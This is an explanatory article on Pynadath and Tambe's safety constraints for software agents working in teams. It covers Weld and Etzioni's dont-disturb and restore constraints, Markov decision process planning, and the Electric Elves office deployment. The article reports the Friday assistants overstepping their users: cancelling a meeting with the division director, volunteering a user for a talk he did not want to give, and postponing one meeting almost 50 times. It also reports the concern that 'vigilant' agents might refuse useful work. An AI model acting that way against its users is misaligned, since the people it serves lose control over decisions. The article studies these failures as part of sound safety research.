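# Pynadath and Tambe's "Revisiting Asimov's First Law": safety constraints for agents in teams

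## What did Weld and Etzioni ask of researchers in 1994?

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), by David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, is about keeping software agents safe when they work in teams alongside people. An agent is a program or robot that chooses actions on someone's behalf. Pynadath and Tambe, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, let people impose rules that an agent must obey even when its own calculation favours breaking them. They proved that their planning algorithm enforces the rules, and they reported results from a team of software assistants that had served their own office. The paper's subtitle, *A Response to the Call to Arms*, refers to an appeal made seven years earlier.

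Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington made their appeal in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). They took the title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must follow three laws. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov worked out the laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940, according to *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), and they first appeared in print in the 1942 story "Runaround".

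Weld and Etzioni took an order of priority from Asimov's fiction: an agent should avoid harming people first and obey them second. Their examples are everyday ones. Someone tells a construction robot to fill a pothole, and it does, but it leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Someone tells a "softbot", a software robot, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape. Both agents carried out their orders but did harm, because people who give orders seldom list everything they want protected.

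Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way of making them safe. They asked their colleagues four questions: how to formalise the notion of harm, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without excessive computation, how it should resolve conflicts between its goal and the need to avoid harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. They answered the first three in technical detail and sketched an answer to the fourth, but did not claim to have found the right design. Their formal work was meant to show what kind of problem programming Asimov's law poses.

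### Two constraints: dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni wrote about classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program receives a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Any sequence that reaches the goal counts as a solution, even if it destroys somebody's documents on the way. Weld and Etzioni proposed giving the planner constraints as well as a goal.

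The stronger of their two constraints is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence, and it forbids the agent ever to make C false. Let W₀ describe the world at the start, and let Wⱼ describe it after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of putting particular objects in place of the variables in C:

if W₀ entails Cθ, then Wⱼ entails Cθ.

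Under this constraint, any instance of C that holds at the start must still hold after every action. Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it guarantees to respect all such constraints.

The "if" matters because it makes the agent responsible only for damage that it would add. Suppose C states that all the files of a user named Gore are protected against reading. The agent may not make any of them readable, but if one is already readable when the agent begins, the agent has no duty to protect it.

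A set of dont-disturb constraints can never contradict itself. Each constraint requires only that the agent preserve facts that held in W₀, the state in which it started. Those facts all held together in W₀, so W₀ satisfies every constraint, and an agent that does nothing violates none of them. Ordinary rules of the form "keep C true" can conflict, since one may require a door to be open and another require it to be shut, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such rules is consistent.

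Weld and Etzioni give an extreme example of this, the constraint dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which contains a contradiction. They read it as an order to leave the truth value of every instance of P unchanged. That reading treats P(x) and ¬P(x) as separate constraints. Taken as a whole, the sentence is false from the start, so the formal condition would restrict nothing. Neither reading produces a conflict. However, the guarantee covers only the constraints. The user's goal may still be impossible to achieve under them, in which case the agent should refuse the order.

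For many purposes dont-disturb is too strict. Somebody who wants a pan has to open the drawer, and nobody minds so long as the drawer is shut again afterwards. The weaker constraint, restore(C), therefore applies only to Wₙ, the state of the world when the plan is complete, and it gives way to the user's goal G:

if W₀ entails Cθ, then either Wₙ entails Cθ or G entails ¬Cθ.

With restore(compressed(f)), for example, an agent may uncompress a file to print it but must compress it again before it finishes. If the user ordered the agent to leave that file uncompressed, the agent follows the order instead. Weld and Etzioni resolve conflicts entirely by a fixed ranking, in which dont-disturb outranks the goal and the goal outranks restore.

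### The disk-space example

Return to the softbot with the full disk, and give it this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

Every f that is a file on the disk or has a copy on tape at the start must continue to meet at least one of these conditions. The planner builds its plan one action at a time and now considers adding the command that deletes a document, paper.tex.

Before adding an action, the planner compares each of its effects with each constraint, using a function called "violation". The function returns "true" if the effect necessarily breaks the constraint and "false" if the two cannot conflict. Otherwise it returns the condition under which they conflict. Deleting paper.tex makes isa(paper.tex, file) false, so the "or" in the constraint is then true only if the document is on tape. The function therefore returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means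 the deletion does harm if the document is not on tape.

If the result is anything other than "false", the planner must attempt one of four repairs that Weld and Etzioni describe. It can disavow the threat by showing that the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing important. That fails here because paper.tex exists when the agent begins. If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition S, the planner can confront the threat by adding a subgoal that makes S false when the action runs. That fails too, because the delete command removes the file unconditionally.

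Evasion works here. The planner ensures that the conflict condition returned by the function will be false once the action is complete. For paper.tex, it adds the subgoal of having the document on tape at the moment of deletion, so the finished plan archives the file and then deletes it. If the agent can't archive the file, it falls back on the last repair, which is to refuse. It drops the delete command and backtracks to look for another way to free space. If every way would destroy documents that exist nowhere else, the agent turns down the user's request.

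Checking an action against a constraint takes little computation. The running time grows with e × c, where e is the number of separate facts in the action's effects and c is the number of elementary statements in the constraint. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that it is harder to estimate how many plans the planner must examine before it finds a safe one. Rejecting harmful actions narrows the search, which may speed it up, but it may also drive the search much deeper or keep it from ever halting. Weld and Etzioni's claim of tractability therefore covers detecting harm but not finding a plan that avoids it.

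The planner handles tidiness in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring the restore constraints. It then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan's actions disturbed and extends the plan to meet as many of these goals as it can. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner checks the added actions too. The method can fail when two actions could achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess can't be undone, because it does not go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni had not seen this failure in the cases they investigated, and they attribute this to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

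### Utility functions, vigilance and other loose ends

Weld and Etzioni preferred a "satisficing" agent, which accepts any plan that meets its goal and its constraints. They decided against having the agent avoid bad states of the world by using a utility function, which ranks states by how good they are, because this could take too much computation. The agent would have to search for the best plan, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan.

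Weld and Etzioni conceded that constraints can express less than utilities can. Constraints do not capture how much an outcome matters. A dont-disturb constraint cannot express that losing a thesis is far worse than losing a shopping list, or that a large gain elsewhere justifies a slight risk to the list.

They found two other options no better. An agent could be required to prove in a general logic of time that each action is harmless before taking it, which is elegant but computationally infeasible. Or engineers could tune a simple reactive agent, one that responds to its surroundings without planning, until it behaves safely. They would have to repeat the tuning for every goal and for every user with a different notion of harm.

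Weld and Etzioni were openly doubtful about the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. They called an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, and noted that the familiar prompt asking whether a user really wants to delete all files is a primitive example. One could extend the constraints with an extra argument that specifies whether they govern the agent itself, a person called Sam, or everyone. But an agent that tidies up after Sam does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it may undo his work or start clearing away while he is still busy. They guessed that users would find vigilance extremely annoying. In a world it cannot fully observe, a vigilant agent might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

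All of this relies on the standard assumptions of classical planning: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, only the agent causes change, and its actions are indivisible and have entirely predictable effects. Few places where people would want an agent's help meet these assumptions. In an office, colleagues move files and meetings while the agent is still planning, and a message may not reach its reader. Once an action has, say, a one in a hundred chance of making C false, dont-disturb(C) is a poor guide. Enforced strictly, it rules out the action however much good the action would do, and anyone who relaxes it needs a way to say how much risk is acceptable.

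Weld and Etzioni ended with a list of open questions. They considered the most important to be how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They also asked whether constraints are the right way to represent harm, how the safety of agents relates to the older field of software safety, and what guarantees an agent could give about the resources it uses up. Another question was whether an agent could handle tradeoffs without resorting to "expensive decision theoretic techniques", which bears directly on Pynadath and Tambe's later work.

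### The decision-theoretic alternative

Pynadath and Tambe instead adopted the computationally demanding techniques. Their basic tool is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) connect this model with AI planning in their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. They define an MDP by a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and numerical rewards and costs. "Markov" means that each state is assumed to contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future.

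A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Unlike a classical plan, it specifies an action for whatever happens, including outcomes the agent did not want. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from starting there and following the policy. If the process has no fixed end, this total might grow without limit, so each reward is multiplied by γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, once for every step that passes before the agent receives it. Present-day work on learning agents uses the same terms. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

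The best achievable value V(s) of each state obeys an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. With R(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in state s, less the cost of the action, it reads:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) },

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the places where that action may lead. The definition is circular, since each state's value depends on the values of others.

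Value iteration solves the circular equation by starting with any guess at the value of every state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the equation, calculated from the previous guesses. The guesses converge on the true values, and when they have nearly stopped changing, the action that achieves the maximum in each state gives the optimal policy.

An office robot in Boutilier and colleagues' survey shows how this kind of looking ahead can lead to choices that no fixed ranking of errands would produce. The robot has mail to deliver and an unanswered request for coffee. It earns 1 at each stage when no mail is waiting and 3 at each stage when no coffee request is outstanding. Mail delivery always succeeds, but an attempt to deliver coffee succeeds only three times in ten. The example runs for a fixed number of steps, without discounting. With two steps left,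 the robot should collect and deliver the mail for a certain reward of 1, because fetching coffee and trying once to deliver it has an expected reward of only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With three steps left, coffee is the better choice, at 2.43 against 2.0, because the robot can try twice and an early success is rewarded at two stages.

Weld and Etzioni were largely right that solving an MDP takes a lot of computation. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them, so twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million states. Boutilier and colleagues cite a proof that classical planning time can also grow exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. They treat classical planning as a special case of the MDP in which every action has a single certain outcome and only reaching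 the goal earns a reward. Whether the general method is practical therefore depends on whether the particular job is small enough or regular enough.

Pynadath and Tambe had in mind adjustable autonomy, an agent's ability to vary which decisions it makes itself and which it hands to a person. As Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) explain in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, the person often decides better than the agent, but interruptions are a burden, the person may not answer, and the rest of the team may be kept waiting. An agent using an MDP can treat "ask the user" as one more action, with a penalty and a probability of getting a reply, and weigh it against acting alone. The resulting policy is optimal only according to the probabilities and rewards that a designer has written into the model. Users may know better, so Pynadath and Tambe added explicit safety constraints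 to this method, which Weld and Etzioni had hoped constraints would make unnecessary.

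## What went wrong when software assistants acted for a team?

Pynadath and Tambe had seen agents make bad decisions in their own office. On 1 June 2000, the Information Sciences Institute began running Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that handled small chores in coordinating a research group. Each member had an agent called Friday, named after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which acted for that person when dealing with the other agents. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) report in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* that the team had almost a dozen assistants and ran continuously for seven months.

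Friday most often dealt with lateness. It tracked its user through the calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm handheld computer. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday could postpone it and notify the other Fridays, which told their own users. The agents also posted their users' whereabouts on a web page, ordered meals, including many lunches by fax, and could volunteer their users to speak at the weekly research meeting.

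Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues described the whole system in *Electric Elves* (2002). It had about 15 agents, nine of which acted for individual people. The others included two matchmakers, which found people with suitable skills or interests, and a flight tracker for visitors. The agents monitored 1,128 meetings and rescheduled 230 automatically, while people rescheduled another 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues, in an article first published in 2002, reported fewer monitored meetings, nearly 700 between June and December 2000. They also found more frequent delays, affecting about half of most users' meetings. The totals conflict, but in both papers the agents did much of the rescheduling themselves and people still stepped in regularly.

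The group chose its speakers by auction. Each Friday submitted a bid stating whether its user was able and willing to give the talk. Chalupsky and colleagues list eight auctions between July and November, six of which the agents settled without human help. One closed after only four bids, and in another the winner was willing but, according to the bid, not able to give the talk. People chose the speaker in the other two because of special circumstances, such as a visitor.

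### Why asking the user stopped being safe

Asking the user is often the cautious choice when one agent serves one user, but in a team, an agent waiting for an answer may hold up everyone else. Earlier researchers had proposed several rules under which an agent should hand over a decision if doing so has a higher expected value, if the agent is very uncertain, or if its mistake could cause serious harm. These rules work well when the person answers promptly. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) identified the agent's inaction while it waits as a source of failed coordination in its own right.

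Suppose a meeting starts at three and Friday's user is still on the road at five to three. Friday has three options. It can decide for itself, but if it wrongly announces that its user isn't coming, the others may start without somebody they need. It can hand the decision to the user, who probably knows better, but the others will have to wait in the meeting room until the user answers. Or it can delay the meeting by 15 minutes, which disrupts everyone's schedule but gives the user time to reply or turn up.

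How long users take to answer depends heavily on where they are and what the question is. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to respond when Friday opened a dialog box on their workstation, and an hour when it sent a message to a Palm. Users took about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a talk.

A second difficulty with teams is that sensible decisions by individual agents can add up to a poor result. If one person is always the most capable and willing speaker, that person may win the auction week after week. The agent running the auction therefore has reason to consult the human team leader, who may also be slow to respond.

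### Decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first version of Friday learned from examples using C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests. The designers took the idea from CAP, an earlier assistant that learned its user's preferences for scheduling meetings. Whenever a decision came up during training, Friday recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. C4.5 used these records to build a tree that chose an action. Friday also asked whether the user would want it to make such decisions alone in future, and C4.5 used the answers to build a second tree, which determined whether Friday would act on the first tree's choice or ask the user.

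Early results were encouraging. *Electric Elves*, a report Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues wrote in 2000 while C4.5 was still in use, describes a two-week trial with five people, after which the group extended the system to ten. Friday correctly postponed meetings for people who were driving to the institute and could not reply. But when the second tree's output was to ask the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, wasting the time of colleagues who had arrived for the meeting. The designers therefore had Friday follow the first tree and act alone if the user did not respond within five minutes.

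The time limit improved performance, but once the system ran around the clock, it produced failures that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic. In one, Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because C4.5 had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples. C4.5 tries to classify cases correctly but treats a serious mistake the same as a trivial one. Pynadath and colleagues had already suspected this weakness after one or two wrongful cancellations.

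Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The time limit directly caused this by forcing Friday to choose an action without a good basis. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. It had tried to ask him first, but when the five minutes ran out, it followed another rule that C4.5 had generalised from too few cases.

A single five-minute limit suited these decisions badly. Scerri and colleagues model a user as equally likely to reply at any moment, however long the request has been waiting. Under this model, a user whose average response time is five minutes answers within the limit about 63 per cent of the time. With an average of an hour, the figure is 8 per cent, and with an average of two days it is less than one in 500. So when users were away from their desks, and for almost every question about giving a talk, an agent that asked first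 would usually wait five minutes and then act without an answer.

In the remaining failure, one Friday assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It had correctly learned to delay a meeting briefly when its user was running late, and it applied that rule correctly each time. But it considered each postponement separately, so it never took into account the other participants' growing annoyance or the possibility of one longer delay.

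Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 could in theory have learned to balance the costs and handle the special cases, but only from a very large amount of data. Friday would have had to collect that data by making mistakes with real meetings.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should plan a sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, instead of making a single, final choice between asking and acting. Each move either gives the decision to a person or agent or changes the team's arrangements to make more time. H stands for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for a change such as delaying the meeting. The first version of Friday, with its time limit, followed H(5)A, meaning that it asked the user, waited up to five minutes, and then decided itself. HDA gives the user extra time by delaying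 the meeting before the agent takes over.

They compare strategies by expected utility, the average benefit after subtracting costs. Let Q_H and Q_A be the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, W(t) the cost to the team of having waited until time t, and P(t) the probability density of the human answering at t. If Friday asks and then takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

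∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + (probability of no answer by T) × (Q_A − W(T)).

The integral covers every moment when the user might answer in time, and the final term covers the case where no answer comes. Asking is worthwhile if the user's decision is much better than Friday's and likely to come soon. Friday should take the decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the two decisions.

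Delaying the meeting reduces the harm from waiting for a reply, but the delay also does some harm. In one version of the model, Scerri and colleagues found that delaying was most useful when the chance of a reply was moderate. Extra time is of little use if the user is about to answer anyway or is very unlikely to answer at all. They also proved that no fixed number of delays is always best, because every number is optimal for some combination of response times and harm from waiting and delaying.

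They then used their estimates for the office to calculate the value of four strategies. The numbers are in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
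| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from an assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. Comparing the other columns is more useful. Asking helps a great deal when the user is in the office, but when the user is away and the meeting is large, it is no better than deciding at once. An agent that always follows the same strategy will therefore sometimes do badly, as the first version of Friday did.

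### How the new Friday planned ahead

The second version of Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process (MDP). Each meeting had its own MDP with 2,800 states. A state recorded the user's location, any reply from the user, the meeting's original time, the time left until its current scheduled time, and its status. There were so many states mainly because the designers divided time very finely.

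In each state, Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The transition probabilities covered whether the user would answer in the next interval and whether the user would move, say from the office to the meeting room. Friday could not observe when its user intended to arrive, so it used location as a clue. The designers also assumed that any answer from the user was correct.

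The reward combined benefits and costs to the user and the team:

- **The meeting itself:** Friday earned a reward if the meeting took place and a further reward if its user attended.
- **Rescheduling:** Each change of time carried a cost that depended on the number of participants, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due.
- **Waiting:** Friday paid a cost if the others had to wait for its user.
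- **Interruption:** Contacting the user had a cost too, which was higher for a mobile phone message than for a dialog box on a workstation.

The designers gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty in the reward, which ruled it out. This was already a hard limit on Friday's behaviour, though one the designers had chosen themselves.

Value iteration then produced the policy. In one example from Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday asks the user what to do if they have not arrived five minutes before the meeting. If there is still no sign of the user at the start time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority. Friday can change course as soon as the user replies or moves.

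The same calculation addresses the earlier failures. One long delay scores better than a string of short ones because the plan includes the penalty for every delay. The penalty for cancelling a meeting by mistake is so large that Friday asks first. If it has no good basis for a decision, it can often get more time instead of guessing when a time limit expires.

### What the evaluation found

The strongest practical evidence comes from heavy daily use by ten people in the research group between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated any of the four failures after the MDP replaced C4.5. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent one another very few emails about delayed meetings, because the Fridays passed on the news.

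The users belonged to the group that had built the system, and no comparable team kept using C4.5 over the same months, so this was not a controlled trial. Scerri and colleagues judged the agents' decisions reasonable but not always optimal, and noted that subjective feedback made optimality hard to measure. Still, the old design had caused several disasters in ordinary use, and they did not recur under the new one, which is good evidence that the new design was better.

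Pynadath and Tambe also checked whether the MDP chose the strategies that their formula predicted. It did in almost every case they compared, except that it often delayed a meeting twice before asking the user, a refinement the simpler formula left out. This agreement shows that the program carried out the theory faithfully, but not that the estimates of response times and costs were right, because the formula and the MDP both depended on the designers' judgements about the same office.

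The theory suggested that Friday hardly needed an MDP for the speaker auctions, because the costs and the pattern of bids varied little from week to week and a single strategy should have been enough. Scerri and colleagues replaced the general program with three lines of code and ran them on the records of three auctions. The MDP had closed these auctions with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the available time remaining, and the short program would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent.

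To find out whether complex strategies mattered outside their own office, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with varying response times, decision quality and penalties. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. When the penalty for waiting was very small, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When the penalty rose quickly, the agent would usually give that member a brief chance to decide and then take over. The longer strategies were most useful between these extremes.

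Scerri and colleagues also tested how much Friday's behaviour depended on the numbers in its reward function. They varied one number at a time, computed a new policy, and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. As the penalty for rescheduling rose, Friday asked more often at first and then less often. When the penalty is small, a mistake matters little and Friday can decide alone. When it is very large, Friday should clearly leave the meeting where it is. The user's input is most useful between these extremes. Small changes around the values used in the office made little difference, but elsewhere a small change could alter the policy dramatically.

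### Limits that learning could not move

Better planning did not give users control over the plan, even when they knew their own habits better than the designers did. A user might know, for example, that she always answers questions in her office just before a meeting. But few users could express this as transition probabilities and a reward function. Friday could try to learn it from experience, but that might take many interactions, and the user would have to tolerate its mistakes in the meantime.

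Learning also made Friday harder to predict. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the MDP version learned some of its probabilities, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time, and that they planned to extend this learning. Each new estimate can change the best policy, and the change can be abrupt. When Scerri and colleagues increased the expected response time in their model, the number of states in which Friday asked its user stayed fairly level and then fell sharply. An agent that had always consulted its user about a certain kind of meeting could therefore start deciding alone, without warning the user.

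Some users of Electric Elves wanted to be sure that Friday would leave the decision to them in particular circumstances. A higher penalty for mistakes would make Friday more likely to ask, but a new estimate elsewhere in the model could still outweigh it. Pynadath and Tambe designed their safety constraints to give these users limits that would hold whatever Friday learned.

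## How do the safety constraints work, and what do they cost?

Users add safety constraints to Friday's planning model, a Markov decision process (MDP), separately from its rewards. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe used the MDP to handle teams and the constraints to give people guarantees beyond what the agent considers optimal. Scerri and colleagues published an extended account in September 2002, with full definitions, the algorithm and the arguments for its correctness.

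### Four kinds of constraint

A user can forbid or require a state, and can forbid or require an action in particular states. Each constraint is a true-or-false test that picks out the states, or the pairs of state and action, that the user has in mind. The policy must then meet a condition on probability:

| Constraint | What the policy must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Probability 0 of ever entering a state that the test picks out |
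| Forbidden action | Probability 0 of ever reaching such a state and taking the forbidden action there |
| Required state | Probability 1 of eventually entering such a state |
| Required action | Probability 1 of eventually reaching such a state and taking the required action there |

Friday's users set constraints by filling in a form rather than writing formulas. They entered features of the situation, such as the meeting time or their own location, and the program turned the entries into a constraint. Some users forbade every state with a meeting at noon, so Friday could no longer postpone one into their lunch hour. In certain states, others forbade every action except asking. For example, a user who always answers questions in her office when a meeting is due could make sure that Friday left the decision to her then. Scerri and colleagues also show a more specific rule, which required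 Friday to hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other participants whether its user was coming.

Forbidding every action except asking in a particular state constrains Friday only if it reaches that state. Requiring Friday to ask also obliges it to reach such a state.

The prohibitions rule out any action with even a small chance, such as one in a thousand, of reaching a forbidden state.

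### How the planner enforces a prohibition

Barring the forbidden states and actions themselves is not enough, because an agent may get into a position where every remaining choice risks breaking a rule. The planner therefore works backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every state that the user has forbidden, and strike out every forbidden action.
2. Strike out every action that has any chance of leading to a marked state.
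3. Mark every state in which the agent must still act but has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
5. Run value iteration, the method that finds the policy with the highest expected reward, on the states and actions that remain.

The repetition ends because the model has a finite number of states, and each round either marks at least one more state or changes nothing. The result is safe because every remaining state has at least one permitted action, and every possible outcome of a permitted action is also a remaining state. An agent that starts in one of these states and takes only permitted actions therefore never leaves them.

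The planner also removes no more than it has to, because in a marked state every choice either breaks a rule at once or could lead to a violation later. If the agent's starting state is marked, no policy can guarantee that the agent keeps the rules.

Scerri and colleagues prove the guarantee by sorting states according to how soon the policy could lead to a violation. A state that breaks a rule immediately gets a mark from the start. Any state with a marked state among its possible successors also gets a mark, so the marks spread to states one step from a violation, then two steps, and so on. States from which the policy can never reach a violation have no marked successors, so they never get a mark. An agent that follows the policy from a given state therefore has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if and only if that state is unmarked.

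To apply the constraints, the planner needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. Suppose Friday learns that its user reaches 60 per cent of meetings on time, rather than 80 per cent. The expected rewards change, and the best permitted action may change with them, but the list of permitted actions stays the same. Friday could therefore keep learning without loosening its user's limits, as long as the model included every outcome that could occur.

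### An invented example

Suppose Friday has asked its user about a meeting and received no answer. It can cancel the meeting, wait for a reply or delay the meeting, and its model gives these actions expected values of 10, 8 and 7. If it waits, there is a 5 per cent chance that the others will start without the user. These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Rules in force | Cancel | Wait | Delay | Friday's choice |
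|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 7 | Cancel |
| No cancelling | Barred | 8 | 7 | Wait |
| No cancelling, and the meeting must never start without the user | Barred | Barred | 7 | Delay |

Forbidding cancellation lowers the expected value by 2 units. Forbidding the state in which the meeting starts without the user lowers it by 1 more, because this also rules out waiting, even though waiting would turn out well 95 per cent of the time.

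A constraint only removes options, so it can never raise the best value available in the model. But these losses are measured by Friday's own estimates. If the user barred cancellation because she knows she always turns up in the end, then Friday's value of 10 for cancelling was wrong, and the rule may leave everyone better off. Scerri and colleagues introduced constraints partly so that users could pass on such knowledge quickly.

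### Why not use a large penalty?

A designer could instead subtract a penalty K whenever the meeting starts without the user. Since this happens 5 per cent of the time, the value of waiting falls from 8 to 8 − 0.05K. If Friday cannot cancel, it switches from waiting to delaying only if 8 − 0.05K is less than 7, so K must be above 20. If Friday can still cancel, no penalty on this state has any effect, because cancelling was already the best choice.

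The required size of the penalty depends on Friday's estimate of the risk. If the designer sets the penalty K at 50, waiting is worth 5.5, so Friday delays the meeting. If Friday later revises the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and nothing else changes, waiting is worth 7.5 and Friday goes back to waiting. The penalty would have to exceed 100 to prevent this. With a constraint, Friday delays the meeting in both cases.

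Such a firm constraint can be wasteful. Even if the risk were one in a million, Friday would have to give up a unit of value to avoid it, which makes sense only if starting the meeting without the user would do more than a million units of harm. A penalty lets Friday accept a risk if it is small enough, which is often what people want. A constraint suits cases where the user cares more about knowing what Friday will do than about the occasional lost opportunity, or where she does not trust the estimate of the risk.

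An infinite penalty comes closer to a constraint, and the designers had already used one to rule out a fourth postponement of the same meeting. This works well as long as the agent has a way to avoid the penalty. But if every action carries some chance of an infinite penalty, every action has a value of minus infinity, and the planner cannot rank them. Scerri and colleagues avoided this problem by recording violations separately from expected reward.

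Weld and Etzioni objected that their own constraints could not express that one loss matters far more than another. Keeping constraints separate from rewards also answers this objection, because the rewards in Friday's model express such differences wherever the constraints leave more than one option open.

### Why requirements are harder

To handle requirements as well as prohibitions, the planner replaces the single value of a state with three items, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F is true if the policy might break a prohibition from that state. N is the set of requirements that the policy is sure to meet, and U is the expected reward. When the planner considers action a in state s, it updates them as follows:

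- F is true if a prohibition covers s, or covers taking a in s, or if F is true in any possible next state.
- N contains the requirements that s or the action meets directly, together with any that every possible next state is sure to meet.
- U is the immediate reward plus the average value of U in the possible next states.

The planner compares actions by F first, then N, then U. An action that cannot break a prohibition beats one that might, whatever their rewards. Among actions with the same F, one that meets additional requirements is better. The planner compares expected rewards only when F and N are equal. This ordering does not rank two actions if each guarantees a requirement that the other does not.

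Scerri and colleagues treat all violations of prohibitions as equally bad, so a single true-or-false value covers all the prohibitions. They list requirements individually because meeting some is better than meeting none. Handling the constraints multiplies the time for each round of value iteration by at most a factor proportional to the number of constraints.

Requirements are harder to guarantee because every possible course of events must lead to the required state or action. Suppose a user requires Friday to reach a state in which she has answered its question, and she answers each request with a probability of one half. If Friday keeps asking, the chance that she has answered none of ten requests is less than one in a thousand, and the probability that she eventually answers is 1, which satisfies the definition. But no fixed number of requests guarantees an answer, and Scerri and colleagues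 chose to count such cases as failures. Their algorithm is therefore stricter than their definition when an agent can loop.

Loops can also make the algorithm too lenient. For example, an agent might have to submit a report eventually, where submitting has a reward of −1 and waiting, which it can do indefinitely, has a reward of 0. The planner first finds that the agent can meet the requirement from its starting state by submitting. Waiting leads back to that same state, so in the next round the planner counts waiting as meeting the requirement too. It then permits both actions, value iteration selects waiting because its reward is higher, and the agent waits forever.

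Scerri and colleagues only sketch their proof for requirements, and the sketch omits this case. A planner could avoid the problem by permitting only actions that bring the agent closer to what the user requires. Friday was unlikely to wait forever, because each meeting had a deadline and the designers had ruled out endless postponement. The proof for prohibitions does not have this gap, because an agent that loops through permitted states breaks no prohibition.

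### When the rules leave no permitted action

Suppose the silent user has also forbidden Friday to delay the meeting. Each of her rules is reasonable, but together they forbid cancelling, waiting and delaying. The planner marks this state and excludes any earlier action that might lead to it. If Friday had a safe alternative earlier in the day, such as asking its user while she was still at her desk and certain to reply, the policy would choose it. Planning ahead can prevent many conflicts in this way.

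If Friday is already in the marked state, the outcome depends on the planner's design. Scerri and colleagues describe one version that applies all the constraints before starting value iteration, which leaves it no action to choose. Their other version computes F, N and U together. F is true for all three actions and no requirements are in force, so the planner picks the action with the highest expected reward, which is to cancel the meeting. Cancelling is certain to break one of the user's rules, whereas waiting would have broken one only 5 per cent of the time. The planner cannot choose the lesser risk because F does not record how likely a violation is.

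Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints never leave an agent stuck like this, because it can always satisfy them by doing nothing. Friday has no such neutral option, because if it does nothing, its colleagues keep waiting and the meeting may start without its user.

The two kinds of constraint also differ when the condition they prohibit already holds before Friday begins to plan. Suppose a colleague has already scheduled a meeting for noon. A dont-disturb constraint against noon meetings would not require Friday to do anything. Under a forbidden-state constraint, Friday starts in violation, and no policy can satisfy the constraint even if Friday moves the meeting at once. The user would have to write a narrower constraint, for example one that forbids only postponing a meeting to noon.

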